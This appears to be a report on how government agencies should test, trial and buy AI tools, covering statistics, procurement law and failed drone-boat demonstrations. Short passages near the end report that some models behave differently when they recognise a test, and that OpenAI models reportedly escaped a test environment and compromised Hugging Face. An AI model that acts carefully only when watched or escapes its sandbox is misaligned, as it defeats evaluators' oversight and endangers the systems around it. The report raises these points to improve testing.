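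These ranges assume that each letter is independent evidence, but letters from the same office tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of letters from each office and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. For ten letters from each of ten offices, with *r* at 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 100 letters count as about 53 independent ones. It is better to spread the same number of letters across more offices.

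Language models add another kind of variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. This matters little when a tool sorts a letter once, but a lot for an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete five steps without a mistake only 59% of the time. An agency testing an agent should therefore run each task several times and count how many tasks the agent completes correctly on every run.

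### Rare and costly errors

An agency needs far more evidence to show that a serious error almost never happens. If a tool fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 299 cases. An agency therefore needs about 300 trials with no failures to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If it sees one failure, it needs about 475 trials. To show a rate below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000.

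This standard also rejects many good products. A tool that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. An agency should therefore either test more cases and allow a few failures, or accept less certainty about the failure rate.

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 letters a year, of which 2,000 are legal notices. A misdirected ordinary letter costs $10 of staff time, while a missed notice costs $20,000 on average. If the tool gets 16% of ordinary letters wrong, those mistakes cost about $157,000 a year. If it misses 1% of the notices, those 20 mistakes cost $400,000 but lower the overall accuracy rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

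The agency can find 300 old legal notices in about two months of post, but for a kind of letter that arrives ten times a year, collecting 300 would take 30 years. Staff can write imitation letters to expose faults, but these only test for problems that somebody thought of. For letters this rare, the agency will usually do better to change the tool's job than to keep testing it. For example, it could send every letter from a court or a law firm to a person, whatever the tool decides.

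### What official guidance asks for

Under M-25-22, OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, US civilian agencies evaluating AI proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". In an audit that summarizes the memorandum, GAO lists testing before award among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do, so an official who has read only the audit could easily think testing is optional. Even under the memorandum's wording, an agency could still argue that testing wasn't practicable.

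OMB's rule about hidden data is one of the memorandum's required contract terms, which mainly govern testing after award. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. The agency must use test data it defined itself, and the data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to the real work. The vendor must provide the access and time the tests need. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must watch closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to check or repeat, where practicable. An agency can also apply these terms to a trial before award, and it should, because it has more bargaining power then.

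The Pentagon needs its own approach because M-25-22 doesn't cover AI in national security systems. It has concluded that it can't test many AI components comprehensively or hold them in a fixed configuration, so its developmental testing office wants repeated tests that continue after a system enters service. The office also wants testers to examine the data sets behind a model and to involve users in design. It plans to rely more on modelling and simulation, which is reasonable for finding faults cheaply but riskier as proof that a system works, as the Army's experience with Future Combat Systems (FCS) showed.

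The main US body for testing methods is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. In August 2026 NIST (2026) invited people who use AI evaluation reports, including procurement specialists, to comment on another draft.

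Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on whether leading models have dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A department choosing a letter sorter needs to know other things. Both countries belong to NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. Its best-practice document, published in July (NAAIMES, 2026), leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests and how to interpret the results, the two things a buyer most needs help with. It also leaves out tests by simulated attackers and most of the special problems of testing agents, for which it refers readers to other guides.

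NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. A universal test that meets a buyer's needs may never exist, because it would have to predict how a product will handle one agency's letters, and the products in the Epic collection scored very differently from one hospital to the next.

### GSA's shared tests

The most developed testing arrangement for civilian agencies is USAi, a platform that GSA launched in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several companies before buying. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reports that a model goes through three evaluations before it appears there. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, another measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.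 David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said the platform compares models head to head and shows agencies the scores (FedScoop, 2025).

GSA officials told GAO that they run reliability tests before awarding multi-year USAi contracts. This spares each agency from repeating the same general tests, and it means someone other than the vendor scores the results. But GSA isn't entirely disinterested, since it negotiates deals with these vendors and wants agencies to adopt the products.

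General tests also can't cover each agency's own work. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), GSA and CAISI agreed in March 2026 to develop ways to evaluate models in users' real workflows on the platform, and to write guidelines for assessments before deployment. GSA says the work will also produce checklists for other agencies. In the meantime, an agency can use the USAi scores to pick two or three models worth trying, then run its own 100 letters through them.

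### Reading a demonstration

Agencies often see a demonstration long before they run a trial. A demonstration is a very small trial, usually under conditions the seller chose. A product that works 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding in three demonstrations in a row. Buyers should ask how many attempts came before the one they saw, who chose the conditions, and what people did out of view.

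The US Navy's drone boats illustrate the problem. In April 2025 the Navy office that buys them publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea Technologies' boats. In July the Navy tested boats from BlackSea and its rival Saronic off California, in an event meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous craft. Reuters obtained videos of the test. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

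A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The software that succeeded in April may have been fine on its own. A buyer can learn how different companies' products work together only by testing them together, including when a nearby boat has stalled or a boat is under tow.

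Evidence from Ukraine could also mislead a buyer. Ukraine's sea drones had done great damage to Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but they are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine's success is strong evidence that small armed boats are useful, but weak evidence that they can steer themselves. Writing down the level of human supervision, as in the restated claim, would separate the two claims.

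In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, software from the defence technology company Anduril. Boats rejected their instructions and went idle, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Sailors towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported the episode that November in an article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints an excerpt. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

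The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors disagreed in the routine follow-up report. They reported continuing safety and security violations and said that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The official summary left out the problem these operators reported, so a buyer should read the operators' notes as well as the summary.

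Anduril's aircraft also had trouble in Air Force tests in Florida that November, when one Altius drone fell about 2.4 kilometres to the ground and another crashed after a spiral descent. The Pentagon still kept buying the Altius, and DroneXL (2025) reports a contract worth $50 million.

### When failing is how a product improves

Anduril answered that engineers find faults by testing, and that a company that tests a lot will fail a lot. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as saying that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the press had picked out a handful of failures. In one Altius trial, routine checks at a separate site found that the launch tube recoiled dangerously. The engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the software, and flew the drone successfully two days later. The company also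 said that it had fixed the fault in the idled boats before testing resumed. A Semafor journalist thought that if failures in testing were the worst anyone could say of Anduril, it was doing very well.

The argument is right about development. The carmakers and missile builders in the defence audits also broke things, and the successful ones did so before they committed to a product. A buyer that punishes every failure will get vendors who avoid hard tests or hide the results. Later events also partly support the boat makers. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy used BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, in a live-fire exercise for the first time in July 2026.

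The argument is strongest when a failure happens early, costs little, and the buyer learns of it promptly. The recoil fault fits fairly well, since a ground check caught it and the fix took two days. BlackSea's accidents are a poor fit because they endangered people and came after the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, so any design fault would have been repeated across a fleet. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the firms supplying autonomy software, and did not publicly explain why.

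If the sailors were right, the May launch fails on disclosure. An engineer can learn from an unpredicted fault, but a buyer can't judge the risk of the next test if the vendor has misdescribed the system. Some of Anduril's improvements also came late. The company said its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine, when jamming cut the hit rate of many drones to between 10% and 15%, and that it redesigned the Ghost as a result. The redesign was a real improvement, but soldiers discovered the problem in combat.

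A vendor can also say "We test constantly" about a product that isn't getting better. Anduril's reply gives the number of tests but no success rate, and the press reports give failures without the number of attempts, so neither lets a buyer calculate how reliable the drones are. One successful flight after a repair proves little, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as low as 5%. Ten successes in a row would put it above 74%. Anduril also said that a brigade with the Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without it, but that comparison doesn't show whether a competitor's drone would have done as well.

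An agency can ask for a log of every test, with the date, version, conditions, result and any fix. If a vendor's system failed 12 of 40 runs in one version, 5 of 40 in the next and 2 of 40 in the latest, under similar conditions, the falling failure rate is good evidence of progress. The agency can use the latest version's failure rate to help estimate current performance, and the speed of improvement to help judge promises about next year's. A vendor that reports only successful runs may have an equally good product, but the agency has no reason to believe so.

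### Where a good trial still falls short

Test results go out of date when the vendor updates the model. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet a performance standard before it goes into use, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. The agency can hold back part of its test set so that it has unseen letters for each update. It also needs a contract that permits the tests. Officials buying a FEMA tool that drafted disaster-prevention plans used an existing contract to save time, and then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after award.

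Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to their developers. A batch of 100 numbered questions sent at midnight doesn't look much like routine work. The agency can make its test harder to recognise by mixing the test letters into ordinary post, in the same format and at the same hours, and can then compare the score with a check of real work. The risk of being misled by a test is small for a tool that only sorts letters but more serious for an AI agent that can spend money or change records, because the agent might behave carefully only when it detects a test.

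Testing an agent can do damage. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agency should test agents on copies of its records, with no connection to its live systems.

Small agencies may have nobody who can design a trial, since even the large ones in GAO's study are short of experts. A small agency can hire a tester who doesn't work for the vendor, as the Army's Project Linchpin does under a separate contract for test services. It can also use results from shared tests. Besides USAi, there is a new NIST programme that scores models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

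Agencies could also pool their test cases. Ten county offices contributing 40 letters each would have 400, which a single office might struggle to prepare. The pooled score would be a good guide to which tool to try, although each office would have only 40 letters to check whether its own mail was unusual. A vendor's contract can prevent agencies from sharing results. OMB says that contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, but this doesn't clearly cover sharing them with another agency. An agency that wants to share its results should get that right in writing beforehand, which FEMA failed to do with its damage-assessment tool.

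Testing also takes time, and not every purchase justifies it. A few subscriptions for drafting emails need little more than a week's trial by the people who will use them. For a system that decides benefit claims, a month of testing is short compared with the two years that VA leaders say a contract award can take. The agency can also do much of the preparation, such as choosing test cases and agreeing on the correct answers, while the paperwork is under way.

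## Choosing between buying now, running a small trial and waiting

An agency can buy an AI tool now, run a small trial, or wait for the technology to improve. The right choice depends on how likely the tool is to work and how much the agency would lose by delaying. Staff work without the tool while the agency tests it, so if it turns out to be good, they could have been doing better work during each month of testing.

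### The case for buying early

When an agency postpones buying a tool that would have worked, claimants wait longer and staff do the work by hand. Auditors examine what agencies bought and don't add up these losses. Officials may have to explain a failed purchase to Congress, but they rarely have to explain waiting a year too long.

The effects of delay are easier to see in weapons buying. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) calls the costs substantial but gives no total. The Air Force's new KC-46 tankers are late, so the Pentagon pays to keep 40- and 50-year-old tankers flying. Such spending leaves less money to fix the problems that delayed the new equipment. Because the Space Force canceled OCX, the GPS control system, satellites already in orbit also can't use some of their most advanced functions.

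A slow purchase can also leave a government with an outdated product. VA leaders said that a contract can take two years to award, and told GAO that approval alone can take up to a year and that many agencies struggle to move from a pilot to regular use. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, said that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't fit AI. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s, when a buyer could have committed to AltaVista or Ask Jeeves just before Google overtook them. That comparison supports buying early, but only on short contracts.

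Since 2025, US defence policy has aimed to buy equipment faster. An executive order that April directed the Pentagon to reform its buying with an emphasis on speed, flexibility and execution, and to cut unnecessary internal rules. On 7 November the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued one memorandum intended to turn the existing system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that would get urgently needed equipment to the forces faster, and another ordering an end to the Pentagon's long-standing process for approving what new weapons must do.

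Congress put part of this into law the next month, in the annual defence policy act. According to *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025), the act makes commercial products the starting point for Pentagon purchases, and officials need senior-level paperwork to choose anything else. It also gives portfolio executives authority over groups of programmes, so one person can make trade-offs among them. Congress dropped proposals to strengthen the government's data rights and left many of the reforms as guidance, so Field expects the results to depend on how the Pentagon carries them out. The Pentagon also now has permanent authority to pay for services by use, which should help cautious buyers as much as hasty ones, because an agency that pays only for what it uses can stop without losing much.

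The last argument for buying early is that people learn some things only by using a product. A trial on 100 letters can measure an error rate, but it can't show how clerks will rearrange their day around the tool or when they will stop checking its answers. Successful product companies plan for this by first releasing what GAO calls a minimum viable product, with just enough features to be useful to customers, and adding the rest in later versions.

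The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, shows the limit of this argument. The Army has worked on it since 2018, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, and has not fielded any of its three versions. The programme produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which don't meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. The Army did need soldiers to wear the headsets to learn this, but a few hundred headsets would probably have been enough.

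### How fast claims go out of date

AI buyers have a further reason to hurry, or at least to keep checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

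At that rate, the time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A model that could do half of all four-hour tasks in April could do half of all 13-hour tasks in October, so a vendor's claim that was false in April may be true by October. Over the two years that a VA contract can take, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold.

Even specialists find AI progress hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. An agency is unlikely to forecast better than Cotra, so it shouldn't spend long predicting what models will do next year and can reassess every few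 months instead.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that one tenfold increase can be much harder than another. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

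A time horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer can't tell from the horizon which of these groups its own work falls into. The trend is a good guide to when to repeat a trial, but it can't replace the trial.

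### Doubt about the model and doubt about the system

Officials who doubt an AI product may doubt that the underlying model can do the task, or that the finished system will work in their offices, with their records and staff. As models improve, doubt about the model shrinks quickly, but better models do much less to fix an old database that the tool has to read or photographs that arrive two days late.

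METR warns against reading its results as a measure of real work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work for an experienced employee. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

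The best evidence on the gap comes from AI companies, which have every advantage in using their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its coding agents' performance as uneven, with worse results on jobs from OpenAI's own staff than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An agency that saw only the training-run figure would badly overestimate what the agents could do for its programmers.

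Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80% of the time (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Estimates projected from METR's tests were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

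These are one commentator's calculations. The longer estimates are projections from a general index of AI ability, and staff may give an agent tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the real-work figures too low. Even if Naam were wrong by a factor of five, the gap would still be about sevenfold. If agents' performance on real work improved at the rate METR reports, it would take about 18 months to reach the level projected for today. Naam finds that at OpenAI it improved much more slowly between June and October.

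The success rate a buyer needs also makes a large difference. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. On Naam's figures, the same company's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A 46% success rate may be very useful to a researcher, who can throw away a failed attempt and try again, but a benefits office usually can't work that way.

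Progress has also been faster where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because the right answer is clear, but that this is harder where success is vague or slow to appear. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The designs are improving, though. METR rated those of Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, as borderline above the bar, whereas a year earlier it had rated models' designs "clearly below the bar". Much government work is also hard to check because it requires judgement, such as deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline, although some tasks, such as sending a letter to the right department, are easy to check.

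An agency can record its doubts about the model separately from its doubts about the finished system. For example, officials might think there is a three-in-four chance that the model can do the task and, if it can, a two-in-three chance that the finished system will work in their offices. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of one in two. Even if a much better model were nearly certain to do the task, the overall chance would rise only to about two in three.

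For work with checkable answers, the doubt about the model should usually be small, and the agency should review it every three months or so. Only evidence from the agency's own setting should change the other number much. (A better model does help a little there, for example by coping with misspelt part numbers.)

### The auditors' answer

GAO's auditors also want speed. They think the Pentagon tends to "fail slow", spending money on a project for a decade before finding out that it won't work. They blame a budget process that makes officials secure long-range funding before they understand the project, and linear development, in which officials fix a programme's cost, schedule and performance at the start and then try to hold to them.

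But they also find that programmes get into trouble by starting too soon. The Navy took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion to build six Constellation frigates before it had finished the basic design, and later cut the class to two ships. According to GAO, nine programmes that have joined the Pentagon's rapid route since 2018 with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them, despite the route's five-year deadline.

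Leading companies start quickly but hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for the minimum viable product. At least every six months, they review each product's business case, including user needs, the product itself, its value and its schedule, and they drop or redirect failing products. GAO again chose firms known for doing this well, so their success doesn't show how often the same practices fail elsewhere. Still, the practices suit AI because an agency can try it on a small scale. The Pentagon's Maven programme gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before it committed to larger purchases.

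The auditors and the reformers therefore agree about starting quickly but disagree about how much money a buyer should commit before it has evidence. An agency can work out that amount for a particular purchase.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose a system costs $100 million and is worth $180 million to the agency if it works and nothing if it doesn't. An $8 million trial would show for certain whether it works, but would delay its use, losing $10 million in value. Let *p* be the chance that the system works.

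If the agency buys now, it pays $100 million and has a probability *p* of getting a working system worth $180 million. Its average gain, in millions of dollars, is 180*p* − 100. If it runs the trial, it pays $8 million and then buys the system only if it works. The system still costs $100 million but is worth $170 million after the delay, so the average gain is 70*p* − 8.

| Chance that the system works | Buy now | Trial first | Don't buy |
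|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$82 million | −$1 million | 0 |
| 50% | −$10 million | **$27 million** | 0 |
| 90% | **$62 million** | $55 million | 0 |

The trial is worth running when 70*p* is more than 8, which means a chance of success above about 11%. Buying now beats the trial when 110*p* is more than 92, which means a chance above about 84%. The second threshold is high because the trial wastes $18 million, through its own cost and the delay, if the system works, but saves $92 million if it fails. Buying outright therefore makes sense only if the system is more than five times as likely to work as to fail.

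The vendor's estimate of 90% therefore favours buying now, while the agency's estimate of 50% favours the trial. If the vendor is right and the agency runs the trial, the agency loses $7 million on average. If the agency is right but buys on the vendor's word, it loses $37 million.

The agency doesn't need an exact discount either, because any estimate of the overall chance between 12% and 83% leads to the trial. In the invented case above, a much better model raised that chance from 50% to 67%, which would not change the decision.

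### When the assumptions change

Real trials sometimes give wrong results, and real delays can cost more than assumed here. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the range of probabilities over which the trial is still the best choice.

| Assumption | The trial is best between |
|---|---|
| Original example | 11% and 84% |
| The trial passes 90% of working systems, but also 20% of failing ones | 34% and 74% |
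| The delay costs $40 million instead of $10 million | 20% and 66% |
| The agency can cancel a failing system after losing $40 million | 11% and 64% |
| A failing system also does $100 million of harm | 11% and 91% |

At a 50% chance, the imperfect trial is still the best choice, but its average gain falls by half, from $27 million to $13.5 million. Money spent on making a trial more accurate, with more letters or better-checked answers, can therefore be worth more than it looks.

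The strongest argument for buying quickly is the cost of delay. Suppose the $180 million builds up evenly over three years that end on a fixed date, so each month of delay costs $5 million. The $10 million in the example then covers a two-month trial. Once the delay costs more than about $66 million, or 13 months, the trial is never the best choice, and the agency should buy if the chance is above 56% and otherwise do nothing. An agency that runs a two-month trial and then has to start a new two-year purchase is far past that point, and its system would arrive with less than a year of useful life left. An agency can avoid this by putting an option to buy in the trial contract, so that a successful trial leads straight to an order.

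Being able to cancel favors buying now. If the agency can leave after losing no more than the $8 million a trial would cost, it should buy without a separate trial, because the purchase itself serves as one. An office with a monthly subscription is in this position. But the loss includes more than the price, so an agency that has shut down its old system and retrained its staff can't leave for $8 million, whatever the contract allows.

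Harm matters most when a failing system makes decisions about people. In the last row of the table, even the vendor's figure of 90% would not justify skipping the trial.

Waiting is the hardest option to judge, because it feels prudent and the benefits lost in the meantime are easy to overlook. Using the same $5 million a month, suppose the agency thinks the system has a 50% chance of working now and a 70% chance in six months. If it waits six months and then runs the trial, it starts using the system eight months late and gains $20 million on average, compared with $27 million from a trial now. Running a trial now, and testing a newer version in six months only if this one fails, raises the average gain to about $31 million.

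Waiting can be better than running a trial now when the system almost certainly doesn't work yet. If the chance that it works is 10% now and 40% in six months, a trial now loses $1 million on average, while waiting gains $8 million. An agency that decides to wait should write down the date it will look again and the result that would change its mind. Otherwise it can easily end up rejecting the system without ever deciding to.

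Whether waiting will fix a fault depends on what caused it. If a letter-sorting tool failed because the model misread bad handwriting, a new version in six months has a good chance of working. If it failed because it couldn't connect to the records database, the fault will still be there in six months unless somebody has repaired the connection. Staff should therefore log the reason for each failure in a trial, as well as the score.

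### Choosing by reversibility and harm

Many purchases are too small to justify this calculation. For those, an agency can ask how easily it could undo the purchase and how much harm a failure would do. The potential harm is serious for at least the AI that OMB calls "high-impact". GAO summarises this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and human safety.

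| | Little harm if it fails | Serious harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Buy now and check the results in use. *Example: a monthly subscription for drafting emails* | Run a small trial beside the present method, with staff still making every decision. *Example: a tool that suggests which benefit claims are urgent* |
| **Hard to undo** | Run a trial first, unless there is strong evidence from a similar office. *Example: a custom letter-sorting system that replaces the old one* | Run a trial, then expand in stages and keep the old system going. Wait if no affordable trial could show that serious errors are rare enough. *Example: a system that decides benefit claims* |

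## Tying payment to evidence, stage by stage

Buying in stages limits an agency's loss only if the agency can stop between stages. Stopping is hard by the end of the first stage, because the vendor has staff waiting to start the next one and the programme office has promised a launch date. A gate helps because the agency decides, before anyone has a result to defend, what evidence it will require to release more money.

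For each stage, the agency has to write down what evidence the vendor must produce, who will judge it, how much money a pass releases, and what happens after a fail. The standard should be one that anyone can check, such as flagging at least 350 of 400 urgent claims, because "satisfactory performance" is too vague to judge. The judge should be somebody who loses nothing if the vendor fails, which usually rules out the programme office. A pass should release only enough money to reach the next assessment, because a vendor that already has the whole sum has much less reason to keep producing evidence.

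A good contract names the possible consequences of failure, such as one repeat test on new cases, a smaller version at a lower price, or the end of the purchase. If it says only that the two sides will discuss next steps, the agency will probably end up paying more. An agency that can't get its data back, or has already shut down its old system, can't credibly threaten to end the purchase. OMB tells agencies to ask bidders for data and model portability, which means being able to move both to another supplier.

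### Three AI purchases with a part missing

The Pentagon's Maven programme had many chances to judge its vendors. According to GAO, its staff met weekly to plan and worked in 90-day cycles. But the early contracts contained no requirements for judging a delivery. Later contracts include them, and officials have also used small awards to try out vendors.

Maven's officials found data rights harder. They held a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff to work out which rights the government needed so that later contracts would stay competitive, and afterwards still wanted more training. GAO doesn't say how much the small awards were worth or compare Maven with a similar programme. The case supports starting with small awards and specifying more later, but it doesn't show how much money this saved.

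FEMA's tool for drafting disaster-prevention plans had no checkpoint after award because officials had ordered it under an existing contract to meet their deadlines. That contract left them little room to add AI terms, such as requiring the vendor to keep testing. FEMA has since retired the tool, though GAO doesn't say why.

An agency in the same hurry can still make further orders depend on evidence. It can buy three months of the service, have its own staff try the tool on its own cases, and wait for the results before ordering more. It loses the vendor's help with testing but keeps control over further spending.

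VA retired a suicide-risk tool that a single vendor had developed under a custom contract. It did so at the right time, before the tool entered production, because the tool added too little to those VA already had. But officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. Those projects would have benefited from a single page listing the scores of the new and existing tools on the same responses, the cost of each extra correct alert, and the reason for stopping. All four agencies in the audit have agreed to start collecting lessons, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to add this to its guidance by July 2026.

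### Milestone B, the legal gate

The most formal gate in US purchasing is Milestone B, where a major weapons programme gets approval to start product development. For years the law required the official in charge, the milestone decision authority, to certify that the programme met a list of conditions, including that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6. The official could not delegate this duty but could waive a condition to meet critical national security needs. After a waiver, budget documents had to state prominently that the programme had not fully met the requirements.

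Congress removed the certification in December 2024, in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) describes the change as aimed at "streamlining" the process by replacing several requirements with factors for approval. Section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code now requires the official to ensure that there is enough information to justify starting development, and that the programme is affordable and has sound plans for reaching production. The official must also confirm that they have considered a list of factors, including whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment.

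The fiscal 2026 act, signed on 18 December 2025, barely changed this rule. It removed one factor, which concerned the work of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what new weapons must do. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the current text, which keeps 14 factors, including the technology demonstration. *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026) explains that the act also updated the dollar thresholds for major programmes, which determine whether a programme must pass Milestone B.

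Considering a factor is a weaker duty than certifying it. An official who knew that a sensor had worked only in a laboratory could not honestly have certified that it had worked elsewhere. The same official can now truthfully record having considered the point, and then approve the programme. Waivers, which used to appear in budget papers that Congress could see, are no longer needed. But the law words each factor as a fact about the programme, so an official who approves an undemonstrated technology may have to justify the decision if a committee asks. Certification did not guarantee much either. The Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia submarine left out several critical technologies even though the stricter rule was in force.

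Few AI purchases are big enough to reach Milestone B, but a civilian agency can copy its paperwork. The official has to sign a written record of the decision, keep the supporting evidence, and send the record to the congressional defence committees within 15 days. If anything later alters the basis for the approval, the programme manager must report it immediately, and the official may rescind the approval. A new version of an AI model is exactly this kind of change. An agency that adopted the rule would reopen the gate after every significant update. (Anyone who cites section 4252 should check the current wording, because the history in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs* shows that Congress has amended it more than a dozen times since 2006.)

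### Contract terms that let the agency stop

A gate does little if the contract obliges the agency to keep paying. Several ordinary contract terms prevent this, and they suit different risks.

Small parallel awards suit an agency that doesn't know which vendor's product will work. If each of three products has a 40% chance of working, and the chances are unrelated, there is a 78% chance that at least one will work. The chances are usually related, though. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the agency's old database will stop every product from working, and otherwise each has a 60% chance. Each product still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 62%, and adding more vendors could never raise it above 67%. Parallel awards therefore protect an agency better against a weak product than against its own problems. For contracts that leave quantities open,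 US rules already require contracting officers to prefer several awards to one where practicable.

A priced option gives the agency the right, but not the duty, to buy more at a price agreed at the start. The agency negotiates that price while other bidders are still competing, when it has the most bargaining power. For AI, the price should be a ceiling, since market prices may fall. An option protects the agency only until the agency exercises it. The Navy exercised its options on the Constellation frigates too early, and it is now reviewing what capability, if any, the two ships it kept will provide.

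Paying for measured results makes the vendor share the risk of poor performance. It needs careful design, because test scores are noisy. Suppose a contract pays a bonus in any month when at least 85 of 100 checked letters went to the right department. A tool that is really right 80% of the time will earn the bonus about one month in eight by luck, and a tool that is really right 85% of the time will miss it more than four months in ten. A payment that rises gradually with the score is fairer, since good and bad luck even out over the year. GSA chose a simpler method for USAi, its shared AI platform, and pays by use because it doesn't expect most employees to use the platform much. That keeps an unpopular tool cheap, but the vendor earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. (Badly drawn incentives can also reward lateness, as the Pentagon's payments on the F-35 fighter did.)

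An agency can also withhold part of each payment until a later test. The sum has to be large enough to make fixing a fault worthwhile for the vendor. If a fault would cost $200,000 to fix and the agency is holding $50,000, the vendor saves money by giving up the $50,000. A small company may struggle if a large sum is withheld for a long time, so holding more money for a shorter period is usually easier on the vendor and just as effective.

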